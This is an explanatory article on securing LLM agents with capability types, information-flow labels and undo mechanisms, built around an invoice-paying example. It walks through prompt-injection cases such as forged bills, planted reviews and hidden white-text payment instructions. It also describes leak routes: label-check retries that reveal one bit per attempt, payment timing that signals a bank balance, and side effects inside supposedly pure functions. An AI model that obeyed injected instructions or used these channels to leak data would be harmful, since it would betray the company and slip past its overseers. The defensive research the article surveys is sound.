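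TACIT was also tested on AgentDojo's four standard domains, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. In this version, most text that could contain an injection reaches the agent only as a `Classified` value, so the agent can't read any instructions hidden in it. One of 1,926 attacks succeeded. The user had asked for a booking at one hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and AgentDojo counted the attack as a success because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer. The company's policy would have allowed the agent to quote the reviews, since they were public.

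It was less clear how much TACIT reduced task completion. Odersky and colleagues describe the results as comparable to those of CaMeL, a defence that labels data at run time. But on the office tasks with o4-mini, TACIT completed 53 percent and CaMeL 81 percent. On the travel tasks with Gemini, TACIT completed 64 percent and CaMeL 1 percent.

### ETAS: checking the order of operations

TACIT controls which resources a piece of code can reach. Some rules also concern order, such as "ask for approval before paying". Tan and colleagues cite a bug report about the agent Goose, in which a session required approval for sensitive tools but a helper that it started ran them without asking. In ETAS, a developer can write the rule as part of a function's interface, and it then applies to everything the function calls:

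`spec ApprovedPayment = Approval.request >> Bank.pay;`

The compiler turns this rule into a small machine with three states: start, approved and violation. An approval request moves it from start to approved, where it stays. A payment request at the start moves it to violation. The compiler also derives from the code a summary A of every sequence of requests that the program might make. If P is the set of sequences that the rule permits, the program is safe when

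every prefix of every sequence in A belongs to P

The compiler checks this by running all the sequences through the machine at once and collecting the states where they end. If none ends in violation, the program passes. If all do, the compiler rejects it. If only some do, the compiler accepts the program but keeps the machine as a run-time monitor, of the kind Schneider described, to stop the program at the first forbidden request.

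ETAS also checks programs that only simulate actions. A developer may want to test the invoice agent with a fake bank that accepts payments and does nothing. Ordinary effect systems drop an operation from a function's type once something inside the program handles it, so the type would not show an unapproved payment to the fake bank. ETAS keeps the request in the summary and rejects the program, even though no money would move.

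Besides preservation and progress, Tan and colleagues prove that

- every sequence of requests that a program makes fits its summary
- every external action that takes effect is in the program's effect set
- no request that gets past the monitor breaks the rule
- simulating an operation never removes its request from the record.

The proofs assume complete mediation. They also assume that outside services either return data of the declared type or fail, and have no unreported effects. The proofs cover a small core version of the language, so a bug in the actual compiler could still break the guarantee.

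The tests mostly checked that the software matched the design. A coding agent written in ETAS completed four of ten scripted scenarios and refused at the expected point in the other six. The compiler was also given six test programs for approving and applying code changes. It accepted the two valid programs and rejected the four with a deliberate mistake, such as a missing approval or a change applied before the approval request. A separate model of the monitor gave the same result as a direct reading of the rules in all 419,712 comparisons. None of these tests involved a live model under attack.

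Tan and colleagues also let agents revise their own code over five rounds, and the compiler checked each version against fixed rules. One agent's accuracy on financial questions rose from 69.9 to 78.9 percent. An agent revised this way can change how it works but can't drop the approval rule from its interface.

The rule requires only that the program request approval once, and then allows any number of payments. The program needs a separate test for whether the manager agreed, and the service that makes the payment has to check that the approval was for this invoice and this amount. A linear approval, as in Move, would limit the number of payments, but it wouldn't ensure that the approval matched the invoice unless the approval contained the invoice's details.

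### What the checker has to trust

A type system's guarantee covers only code that the compiler checks, and every practical system has some code that goes unchecked. Scala's safe mode lets programmers mark a library as `@assumeSafe`, which exempts it from the restrictions. *Safe Mode* gives the example of a function that asks the user for confirmation and then sends an email through an unrestricted mail program. Agents can call the function, and the programmer is responsible for making sure it asks. If someone later adds a shortcut that skips the question for "urgent" messages, agents' scripts that call the function will still compile.

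The compiler can also be wrong. Scala's documentation calls capture checking "still highly experimental and unstable". In the forum thread *Capture leak when using varargs?*, a user found that the checker accepted code it should have rejected. The developers wrote a fix, but the user saw the same problem in later builds, and a reply suggested that the checker might not have been switched on. Either explanation would leave an agent without protection. Machine-checked proofs show that the basic theory of capture checking is sound, but Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode still needs a proof.

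Even a more mature checker can fail in an unexpected place. The security company Zellic reviewed Move's verifier and found a flaw in a component that the verifier used to read programs. According to Zellic's *The Billion Dollar Move Bug*, attackers could have used the flaw to skip the checks on local variables and references, potentially putting billions of dollars at risk.

Scala's type system leaves some effects untracked by design. It doesn't track exceptions, the signals that something has gone wrong, because almost any line can cause one. TACIT catches them at run time instead. The forum thread *Capture checking and lateral escape of Labels* describes a related gap. In Scala, the command to break out of a block is implemented as an exception, so nearby error-handling code can catch it by accident. A payment script written to abandon a batch after finding a disputed invoice could instead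 continue and pay that invoice, and the compiler would accept the script.

External commands are a larger hole, because the Scala compiler can't control what another program does once a script starts it. TACIT's documentation includes an example that allows `python`, and a Python program can open any file that its account can open, including classified files. TACIT can block common file commands such as `cat`, but the guarantee is then only as good as the list of allowed commands. Odersky and colleagues recommend running such commands in a sandbox as well.

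Finally, a pure function can leak information through the time it takes. A script could pass `map` a function that runs for ten seconds if the first bit of a password is 1 and finishes immediately if it is 0. The agent never sees the password, but it can see how long the script ran. At one bit per run, a random password of twelve characters would take about 80 runs. The company could limit the number of scripts or make them all take the same time, though this would slow things down.

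### Well-typed and wrong

A program can pass every check and still do the wrong thing. Cetus, an exchange written in Move, lost $223 million in 2025. According to The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library*, the attacker exploited a mistake in a library function that was supposed to detect numbers too large to handle. Dedaub's *$200M Cetus AMM Hack* traces the loss to the calculation of how many tokens a customer had to deposit for a given share of a pool. The calculation overflowed and the function failed to detect it, so the attacker got a huge share for a tiny deposit and cashed it in. Move's types kept anyone from copying a coin, but Cetus's own code authorised the withdrawal.

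OpenZeppelin's *Critical Bug Patterns in Sui Move* collects four recurring kinds of such mistakes from real audits, all in programs that compiled and passed basic tests. In one, a customer could steal funds by naming the wrong pool.

TACIT's interface for the AgentDojo banking tasks has a similar weakness. Its function for sending money takes the recipient as ordinary text and the amount as an ordinary number, and its published signature lists no capability. According to the agent's instructions, any side effect inside `map` happens immediately. The purity rule therefore seems not to cover payments. Inside `map`, a script could apparently send money to an account number taken from a forged bill, or put classified text in the payment's subject line. None of the 288 banking attacks succeeded, but the wrapper would restrict a malicious model less than it appears to.

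The company could define a type `ApprovedSupplier` that only its own trusted code can create, and make the payment function accept nothing else. An account number from an email would then have the wrong type. A type could also enforce the $500 limit, though a run-time check is simpler and works just as well. Types cannot establish that the supplier delivered the goods.

### The cost of typed interfaces

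Odersky and colleagues estimate that the reusable part of TACIT takes about 1,000 lines of Scala, written once by people who know capture checking. Each new domain also needs an interface that describes its tools and data. The airline and shop interfaces were a few hundred lines each, about as long as the tool descriptions they replaced. Moving AgentDojo's domains to TACIT required no changes to the tasks. Compiling a script takes less than a second, far less time than the model takes to write it.

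That seems a fair estimate of the programming, but it leaves out much of the work of getting the interface right. If someone writes `String` where the type should be `Classified[String]`, every script still compiles, but the data is no longer protected. The banking interface suggests that even the system's designers can easily miss such a gap. A language model can draft these interfaces, as Odersky and colleagues propose, but they are part of the trusted computing base, so a person has to review every line. That review has to be repeated when a vendor changes its service. The tools are also young. In spring 2026, VirtusLab's *Safe Scala* noted that safe mode was available only in the compiler's nightly test builds.

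The invoice company needs only a handful of tools for email, files and payments, so it could probably build a careful interface to them. This is harder for a programming agent, because much of its work is running other people's programs, and the types don't check what those programs do.

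## Information-flow labels: restricting where data may go

The invoice agent needs to read the company's bank statement and email suppliers, but capabilities for both would also let it email the statement to a supplier. TACIT's `Classified` type would prevent this leak by hiding the statement's text from the agent. Information-flow labels instead let the agent read the statement but restrict what it can do afterwards.

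### How labels combine

An information-flow label is a mark on data that records its secrecy or trustworthiness, and it passes to whatever a program or model computes from that data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, put labels in an order, written ⊑ and read "may flow to":

- public ⊑ secret
- trusted ⊑ untrusted

Data can move to a more restrictive label but not back. When a result z depends on x and y, it gets the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both of theirs. This is called the join, written ⊔:

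label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

A summary of a trusted bank statement and an untrusted email is therefore untrusted and secret. A secrecy label can also list who may read the data, and the join then keeps only the people on both lists. If the owner, the accountant and a supplier called Acme may read an email, but only the owner and the accountant may read the statement, Acme may not read anything that depends on both.

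### One email and one bank statement

Everything the agent has read is in its context and could influence its next tool call, so the simplest design gives the whole context one label. Suppose the company lets the agent make a payment only if its context is trusted, and send an email only to people who are allowed to read everything in its context.

| Step | Trust label of the context afterwards | Who may read the context afterwards |
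|---|---|---|
| The owner asks the agent to handle today's invoices | Trusted | Anyone |
| The agent opens an email from Acme | Untrusted | Owner, accountant, Acme |
| The agent reads the bank statement | Untrusted | Owner, accountant |

If the agent now tries to send Acme the statement, the software around the model blocks it, whatever the email said and however well the attacker hid the instructions. The software would also have blocked the injected payment of $4,800 once the agent had opened the email, but it would allow an email to the accountant.

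The invariant is that the agent never emails anyone who isn't permitted to read everything in its context. It depends on complete mediation, on each source being labelled correctly, and on tools that pass the labels along. But the same rules stop the agent from paying Acme's invoice or thanking Acme for it.

### Noninterference

Software can check during a single run whether the agent follows the label rules, even though one run can't show whether an answer leaks a secret. A proof can then show that following the rules protects the secret across all runs.

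The property to prove is noninterference: changing data that an observer may not see never changes what the observer sees. Take an observer who may see data labelled n or lower, and write a ~ₙ b if the starting states a and b look the same to that observer. For a program that involves no chance and always finishes, noninterference says:

a ~ₙ b ⇒ run(a) ~ₙ run(b)

If the observer is Acme, a and b could be identical except for the company's bank balance. The formula also covers trust. If the observer sees only trusted data, the formula means that nothing in Acme's email can affect any result labelled trusted.

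### A proof that covers language models

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a version of this for the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for writing agents. The theorem covers every program in the language, including those the model writes during a run. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has checked the proof. The software that runs the agents is also written in Lean, and the proofs apply to it directly.

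A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the theorem compares the probabilities of answers rather than one answer from each run. If the agent tells Acme "Friday" 70 percent of the time and "Thursday" 30 percent of the time, those percentages shouldn't depend on the balance.

They can still differ in one way. LLMbda stops a program that is about to break a rule, and whether it has to do so may depend on a secret. Garby and colleagues therefore allow secrets to affect whether a run finishes, but nothing else that the observer sees. Let P_a and P_b give the probability of each visible result from the two starting states. The theorem says:

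a ~ₙ b ⇒ there is an ω, with total probability at most 1, such that P_a ≤ ω and P_b ≤ ω

Suppose that with a high balance, the agent says "Friday" 70 percent of the time and "Thursday" 30 percent. With a low balance, it says "Friday" 60 percent of the time and "Thursday" 20 percent, and the software stops it the other 20 percent. An ω of 70 and 30 percent covers both cases, so the condition holds. If the low-balance figures were 50 and 50 percent, ω would need at least 70 percent for "Friday" and 50 percent for "Thursday", which adds up to more than 100 percent. The condition would then fail, and the answers would leak information about the balance.

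To construct ω, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running each program, which skips any computation as soon as its label marks it as hidden from the observer. These runs can't depend on hidden data, so they give the same probabilities from a and b. Skipping never makes a visible result less likely, so those probabilities are at least as large as P_a and P_b.

If label checks ignore termination, a run can leak a bit by stopping. This becomes serious if an attacker can repeat the run. Garby and colleagues found such a problem in CaMeL, which checks labels inside a loop that retries failed programs but doesn't track labels in the loop itself. An attacker could test one bit of a secret per attempt, so learning a balance below $65,536 would take 16 attempts. They also found that CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when a program changes it, so a program can reveal a secret by leaving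 a variable unchanged.

LLMbda has two commands for keeping text apart. `fork` copies the conversation for one subtask and restores the original afterwards, and `clear` empties the current conversation. The invoice agent could fork its conversation, clear the copy, and have the model read Acme's email there. The answer would carry the untrusted label, but the main conversation would stay trusted. Without `clear`, the copy would still contain everything the agent had read before. Other systems build this separation into their architecture, but LLMbda lets the programmer choose where to use it.

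### Two failures in 1,296 attacked runs

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori writes a program for the whole task before it reads any outside data. It refines the program on a simulated bank until it works, then runs it on the benchmark's own accounts. The program may include an `endorse` command, which relabels untrusted data as trusted. Garby and colleagues prove that `endorse` can't cause secrets to leak, but it does let untrusted data influence payments.

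The tests combined 16 tasks with nine attacks and ran each combination three times with each of three models. Two of these 1,296 runs ended in a successful attack. For about two-thirds of the combinations, the attack needed a tool call that Randori's program would never contain, so writing the program in advance was enough to stop it. The labels mattered mainly in the remaining 423 runs, which included both successful attacks.

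Both failures occurred with GPT-5.2, on the same combination of user task and attack. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the contents with a different payment request. The program endorsed the contents and sent the money. Garby and colleagues consider this outside the scope of information-flow defences, because the agent would have to recognise from the text that the request was suspicious. That is a reasonable limit on what labels can do, but the invoice agent's whole job is to read documents and make the payments described in them.

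Removing `endorse` blocks that attack, but it also prevents some legitimate tasks. The table shows the share of tasks each system completed when there was no attack.

| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75% | 65% |
| Randori without `endorse` | Not tested | 54% |
| CaMeL with its policy checks off | 67% | 71% |
| CaMeL with its policy checks on | 38% | 38% |

Each figure comes from only 48 runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but CaMeL's drop when its checks are on is large enough to take seriously. Randori avoids a similar drop partly because its model can decide when to endorse data.

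### FIDES, an earlier design

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft had already built FIDES, which tries to keep the agent's context trusted for as long as possible. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the agent only the variable's name. The agent can then do one of three things:

- pass the variable to another tool without reading it
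- ask a quarantined model, which has no tools, to process it and store the answer in a new variable
- read it, which makes the context untrusted.

If the owner asks the agent to post a summary of Acme's email in the company chat, the quarantined model can write the summary and the agent can post it without reading the email or the summary. The decision to post therefore comes from a trusted context. The email could still cause the quarantined model to write a false summary.

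With GPT-4o, 152 of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Hiding data in variables reduced this to 21, and adding policy checks reduced it to zero. These figures exclude cases that the researchers thought were scored incorrectly. The checks also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
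| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

FIDES did worse on travel partly because GPT-4o often used the variables incorrectly. With OpenAI's o1, its score there rose to 68 percent.

FIDES guarantees less than noninterference. It tracks secrets through data that the agent copies or computes, but not through its choice of actions. If the agent emails one supplier when the balance is high and another when it is low, the choice of recipient reveals something about the balance. Costa and colleagues accepted this because they thought noninterference would rule out almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which presents a competing tracker, reports that FIDES missed 23 of 40 such indirect flows and flagged 94 of 140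 cases in which no data had flowed.

Garby and colleagues later proved a stronger guarantee, and other researchers have focused on making such agents more useful. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), FIDES is now part of the company's Agent Framework, a developer toolkit.

### How labels spread

Each item an agent reads can make its context's label stricter but never looser, so restrictions build up as the agent works, a problem called label creep. Ordinary software can limit this by tracking each variable separately, but a language model takes in its whole context at once. The system therefore has to assume that every input influenced the output, unless it can be shown otherwise.

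Splitting work among several agents helps limit how far labels spread, since each agent has its own context. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this with tasks of 20 tool calls. Labels spread less when agents communicated directly than when they sent everything through a coordinator. With five agents and four sensitive calls, using a coordinator raised the share of calls carrying the sensitive label by about five percentage points. Adding agents and giving all the sensitive tools to a few of them also reduced the spread. But someone has to monitor every link between agents, and a fully connected group has 10 links with five agents and 190 with twenty. Even with the ideal arrangement, labels spread to other calls. The simulation used no language models, so these numbers only illustrate the pattern.

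Better tracking can remove an input's labels from results it didn't influence. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates which inputs a model used by examining its attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the text affects later parts. On one agent, the method removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9 percent of real flows. None of 34 attack calls got past a policy that relied on the remaining labels. Still, Xu and colleagues prove that low attention can't rule out influence, so a company that uses this method gives up the hard invariant.

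Tracking can't help when an action really depends on untrusted data, as paying an invoice does. In the programs that Xu and colleagues studied, only 12 to 14 percent of the inputs to a language model had no effect on its output. Most of the labels were therefore correct, and removing them would require a decision to trust the data or release it.

### Ways to relax the restrictions

The strictest way to protect an agent's decisions is to make them all before the agent reads anything. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) describe an agent that saves an invoice containing an attacker's account number on Monday and is told to pay it on Tuesday. In their system, the planner sees only a description of the saved invoice. It writes a complete plan, and a checker follows the labels through every step before anything runs. The checker rejects a plan to pay the account in the invoice because the account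 number is still labeled untrusted.

On AgentDojo, these checks reduced successful attacks to zero but also cut the share of tasks completed from 53 to 29 percent. The planner gets only one attempt per request, so it can't adapt to a document's contents or revise a rejected plan.

A system can let through a little untrusted information by restricting the form of an answer. The quarantined model might have to answer yes or no, or choose one of n categories, which limits the attacker's influence to log₂ n bits per answer. FIDES can record the answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer where it would reject free text. The agent loses any detail that doesn't fit the format. Even one bit can do harm if the question is "Should I pay this invoice?" Forty yes-or-no answers are enough to specify a twelve-digit account number, so the company would have to limit the number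 of questions too.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system in which trusted code can check a value from untrusted text and release it for one specific purpose. The company could release an invoice's total for use as a payment amount, but take the account number only from its list of suppliers. In 400 test runs on programming tasks, the system completed 231 safely and allowed no unauthorised actions. Someone has to write a check for each kind of value, and a value that passes can still be wrong, as when a forged invoice lists a valid amount such as $480.

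A person can also decide to change a label. Relabelling untrusted data as trusted is called endorsement, and making secret data less secret is called declassification. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extended FIDES so that the agent knows the labels and rules and can ask a person to endorse data. If an email lists ten tasks, the person can endorse it once instead of approving ten separate actions. With OpenAI's o4-mini, this reduced requests for human input across AgentDojo from 37 to 19, while the share of tasks completed fell from 76 to 73 percent. The researchers counted the requests a person would have received and assumed the person would approve them.

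Endorsing a whole email is riskier than approving one payment. If the owner endorses Acme's email, the agent will also trust the instructions in white text that the owner couldn't see. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval screen to future work, and warn that people who get too many requests start approving them without thinking. The researchers chose not to offer declassification because whether to share a secret usually depends on who will receive it and why, so a person approves each message instead.

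*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that measure how much information an output carries about its inputs. Such labels could allow a harmless receipt and block a copy of the statement, but the company would then rely on an estimate.

### Covert channels

Labels follow data only through the routes that the software tracks. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it can't pass its user's data to anyone else. The program could leak the data by writing it to a file, or by encoding it in the amount billed for the service. Lampson used the term "covert channels" for routes that nobody intended to carry information.

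For example, some systems prevent a program from writing to a file while another is reading it. A program that may only read can open the file to signal 1 and close it to signal 0. An accomplice can tell which bit was sent by trying to write to the file. The program could also vary how much it computes, and the accomplice could detect the change in the computer's speed.

Language models have introduced new channels of this kind. Many services send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes how an eavesdropper can infer the topic of an encrypted conversation from the size and timing of these pieces. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) surveys related attacks, including some that use a service's response times. Neither FIDES nor the LLMbda theorem covers timing.

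An attacker could exploit this without getting any secret text past the labels. Suppose the company lets the agent pay suppliers after reading the bank statement. The attacker could hide instructions for the agent to pay Acme in the morning if the balance is high and in the afternoon if it is low. The payment would look normal, but Acme would learn from its timing whether the balance was high or low.

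According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner argued in 1975 that designers could close the storage and billing channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert channels seemed to slow the system unreasonably. The invoice company can at least narrow the payment-timing channel by having the payment service send all approved payments at the same time each evening. Acme would then learn nothing from the hour of the payment, though it might still learn something from the day.

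## Reversibility: guaranteeing that an action can be undone

Suppose the company wants its agent to clear duplicate files out of the invoice folder. Neither a payment cap nor a label can distinguish a duplicate from the only copy of an invoice. The company can forbid deletion, or it can allow deletion and tolerate mistakes, provided that someone can restore any file the agent deletes.

The hard invariant describes what the company can recover:

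at every moment, the company can return the folder to its state at any time in the past D days

A change to a file can be undone, whatever the model outputs, if a component that the agent can't alter saves the old version before each change and keeps it for D days. D has to cover the time it takes to notice a mistake and restore the files. With a limit of 48 hours, an invoice that the agent deletes at 6 p.m. on Friday is permanently deleted before anyone opens the folder on Monday morning. Keeping a fixed number of versions is riskier than keeping every version for a fixed time, since an agent that saves a file twenty times can push the original out of a twenty-version history.

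### The agent's context and the state of the world

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates the agent's context from the state of the world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, because the context is only stored text. The world includes files, bank balances and bookings, and only some changes to these can be undone. Restoring the context alone can do harm. If the software cuts the invoice agent's context back to a point before a completed payment, the agent has no record of the payment and may make it again.

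Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes:

- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, don't change the world.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Deleting a new file reverses its creation.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a later action can make the result acceptable, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- Irreversible actions have neither. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of the only copy of a file.

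They define the reversibility ratio of a task T as

ρ(T) = (idempotent and reversible tools) / (all tools available for the task)

Suppose the invoice agent has six tools, which read emails, read the bank statement, add a file, delete a file, send an email and make a payment. Without backups, only the first three are reversible, so ρ is 0.5. If the company saves every version of every file, deletion becomes reversible and ρ rises to 0.67. A better model wouldn't change the ratio, because it depends only on the tools.

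The ratio is crude, though, because it weights every tool equally. Giving the agent four more tools that only read data would raise ρ to 0.8 without making anything safer. Zhai and colleagues also conclude that a run of n steps contains, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions that are hard or impossible to undo. That holds only if the agent uses the tools that take such actions at least as often as its other tools.

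Their rule for undoing work is more useful. When a user changes a request halfway through a task, the software finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. It returns to the point just before that action and undoes or compensates for the steps after that point. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools, the rule produced results about as good as starting again and discarded about one-fifteenth as many completed steps.

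### Ways to keep an action reversible

An action is easiest to undo before it takes effect. Databases use atomic transactions, which group several changes and then commit or discard them all together. This helps an agent only if its tool leaves the transaction open. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a tool for the SQLite database that committed each update before returning a result, so a rollback command sent afterwards had no open transaction to undo.

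Staging extends the idea beyond databases. *Cordon* (2026) describes transactions for agents in which software can roll back local changes, such as file edits, but must hold anything that outsiders would see. Before releasing a message, the software checks whether the agent has the authority to send it and whether its contents come from permitted sources. A payment service stages payments in the same way when it holds drafts and sends them to the bank each evening.

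With a delay window, a system accepts a request but postpones its effect. Railway (2026), a company that hosts software and databases, now waits 48 hours before carrying out a request to delete a storage volume, even if the request comes from a program. The customer can cancel in the meantime.

Undoing a change that has already taken effect requires a copy of the earlier state. A snapshot records everything at one moment, so restoring last night's snapshot loses today's work. To recover that work, a database can write each change to a write-ahead log before applying it. Someone who has kept both the snapshot and the log can then replay the changes up to the second before a mistake. Railway's documentation describes both methods. It also warns that restoring a backup removes any newer ones, so an agent with permission to restore could destroy recent backups by choosing an old one.

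### A saga for a paid invoice

The company can't restore a snapshot of its bank or its suppliers. For jobs that spread over several systems, it can use a saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in 1987. As Chang and Geng explain in *SagaLLM* (2025), a saga splits the job into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ. Each step either completes or has no effect, and each has a compensation C that offsets it. If step Tⱼ fails, the software runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order:

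Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁

A saga for a $480 invoice from Acme could look like this.

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | File the invoice | Move it to a folder for rejected invoices |
| 2 | Add $480 to the month's total | Subtract $480 |
| 3 | Pay Acme $480 | Get a refund from Acme |
| 4 | Record the payment in the ledger | Add an opposite entry |
| 5 | Email Acme a receipt | Email a correction |

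Suppose Acme sent the invoice twice, and step 4 fails because the ledger already contains a payment for that invoice number. The software asks Acme for a refund, waits for the money, then subtracts $480 from the total and moves the file. If it reduced the total before the refund arrived, the agent could spend the $480 again, and the company could have more than $5,000 out of its account.

Even a successful refund doesn't fully undo the payment. The bank may keep a fee, and the company goes without the money until the refund arrives. Other people can also act while the job is unfinished, which is why Chang and Geng describe sagas as relaxing the usual requirements of atomicity and isolation. Acme might ship a second order before it sees the refund request, or refuse to return the money, and then a person has to take over. Checking the ledger for duplicates before paying could prevent most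 of these problems.

Someone also has to decide what the compensations are. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) points out that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find each tool's compensation and its inputs, and the model can get either wrong. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) instead proposes writing the compensation into the rule that authorises the action. That rule would also authorise the compensation in advance, so a refund request wouldn't have to wait for a new permission. The proposal doesn't settle what to do when several agents' actions overlap and undoing one agent's work may require changes to another's.

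A saga can also go wrong if the software doesn't know which steps took place. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated services that carried out a request but lost the reply. Two small Llama models completed 84 percent of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When the reply was lost, they recovered in only 47 percent of the cases they could otherwise complete. Agents that simply tried again repeated the action in 53 percent of trials, which in the invoice company would mean paying a supplier twice.

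Idempotency keys, which let a service recognise a repeated request, fixed this problem on the two payment tasks. Recovery rose from 40 to 100 percent for a subscription renewal and from 65 to 100 percent for a wire transfer. Across all twelve tasks, recovery rose only from 43 to 53 percent, because most of the simulated services didn't support the keys. The agent's software therefore can't guarantee recovery without support from the services it calls.

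### When restoration is exact

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

- Something has recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- Whoever is responsible for the action can already write that state back, without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A saved copy of an invoice meets the first condition but not necessarily the other two. The company may need a supplier's help to restore a shared record, and a backup can't undo the disclosure of a bank statement to a supplier. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can later delete the message. A correction is probably good enough for an email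 with the wrong payment date but not for one containing a password, so the company has to stop an email with a password before it goes out.

Waghmare and Sufi turn these distinctions into five classes and apply them to a registry of 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol servers.

| Class | What recovery requires | Example | Suggested policy | Tools in the registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing | Reading an invoice | Act freely | 333 |
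| R1: restorable | All three conditions | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify someone | 31 |
| R2: compensable | A known action with a limited cost | Cancelling an order for a fixed fee | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 |
| R3: hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who can open a folder | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4: irreversible | No recovery is possible | Sending a bank statement to a supplier | Never act without approval | 115 |

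Their software classifies each call by its tool and its arguments, and assigns R4 to any call it doesn't recognise. A company can lower an edit's class by saving a copy first, but the original class applies unless the software gets confirmation that the copy exists.

Of the 203 tools that can change something, the registry lists 115 as irreversible and only 31 as restorable. These labels are AI-assisted drafts. Sufi reviewed a selection of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. Of the 148 resulting ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were more severe and six were less severe. Disagreement was greatest in the restorable class, which matters most for an undo guarantee. Only one of its 31 tools kept that label, and the other 30 moved to more severe classes. The review was not independent, so it doesn't show which labels are right, but it does show that a tool's description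 often leaves out what a rating depends on, such as who might see the change and who can reverse it.

Waghmare and Sufi then applied a gate based on these classes to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AgentDojo and τ²-bench. Once the agent had read any data, the gate treated every tool that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination was on an approved list. The researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks. The gate would have required approval before all 29 of these actions, whereas simply requiring approval before every change would have caught 18.

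The other 11 cases all depend on the choice to treat fetching a web page as a possible data leak. When the researchers treated it as ordinary reading, the gate also caught 18. The choice is reasonable, since a web address can contain stolen text, as the `ping` leak showed for hostnames. But the result supports watching web requests more than it supports the five classes. The gate would also have interrupted the agent for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 runs without an attack, compared with 1,895 times for the simple rule.

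### Restoring a file after someone else has changed it

Let s be a file's original contents, a the agent's mistaken edit and b a colleague's later edit. The file now contains b(a(s)). Restoring the snapshot produces s, which removes the colleague's work too. The company wants b(s), the file as it would be if only the colleague had edited it.

If the two edits affect separate parts of the file, their order doesn't matter:

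b(a(s)) = a(b(s))

Applying the inverse of a then leaves b(s). A three-way merge does this by comparing the original, the agent's version and the current version. Waghmare and Sufi tested it against two simpler methods on four small text files and got the same result for each file.

| Colleague's later edit | Restore the snapshot | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
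| None | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| In another paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file for a person | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |

They found similar problems with Git, which records versions of software projects. The documented way to undo a commit (a saved set of changes) is to move the project back by one version. This worked for an ordinary commit. But when a colleague had committed afterwards, it removed the colleague's commit from the current version and left the agent's in place. It also failed to restore Git's record of an unfinished merge, although the registry had classed committing as restorable.

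In SQLite, the agent created a table and a colleague then added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action returned the database to its original state but destroyed the colleague's row. A test that only compared the database with the earlier snapshot would have counted this as a perfect recovery. For changes to an existing row, a safer method was to save the old value and restore it only if the row still contained what the agent had written.

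These tests show that a restoration can destroy somebody's work even when the invariant at the start of this section holds. They don't show how often such conflicts arise, because they used small examples and never had two people writing at the same moment. The company could add a rule that no restoration may remove a change made by anyone other than the agent, but some recoveries would then have to wait for a person.

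### Systems that undo work automatically

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, describes rollback as the rarest capability. The systems that offer it differ mainly in whether they restore files, compensate for outside effects or refuse actions that cannot be undone.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves a checkpoint of an agent's context and working folder each time the model makes a decision. If the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier checkpoint. The software then restores the context and folder and adds a short summary of the failed attempt, so the agent is less likely to repeat it.

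In one task, the agent had to repair a program library and preserve six deliberately damaged test files. It ran a command with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An ordinary agent replaced them with files that behaved correctly but weren't identical to the originals. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the checkpoint just before the command, recovered the originals and kept its earlier repairs.

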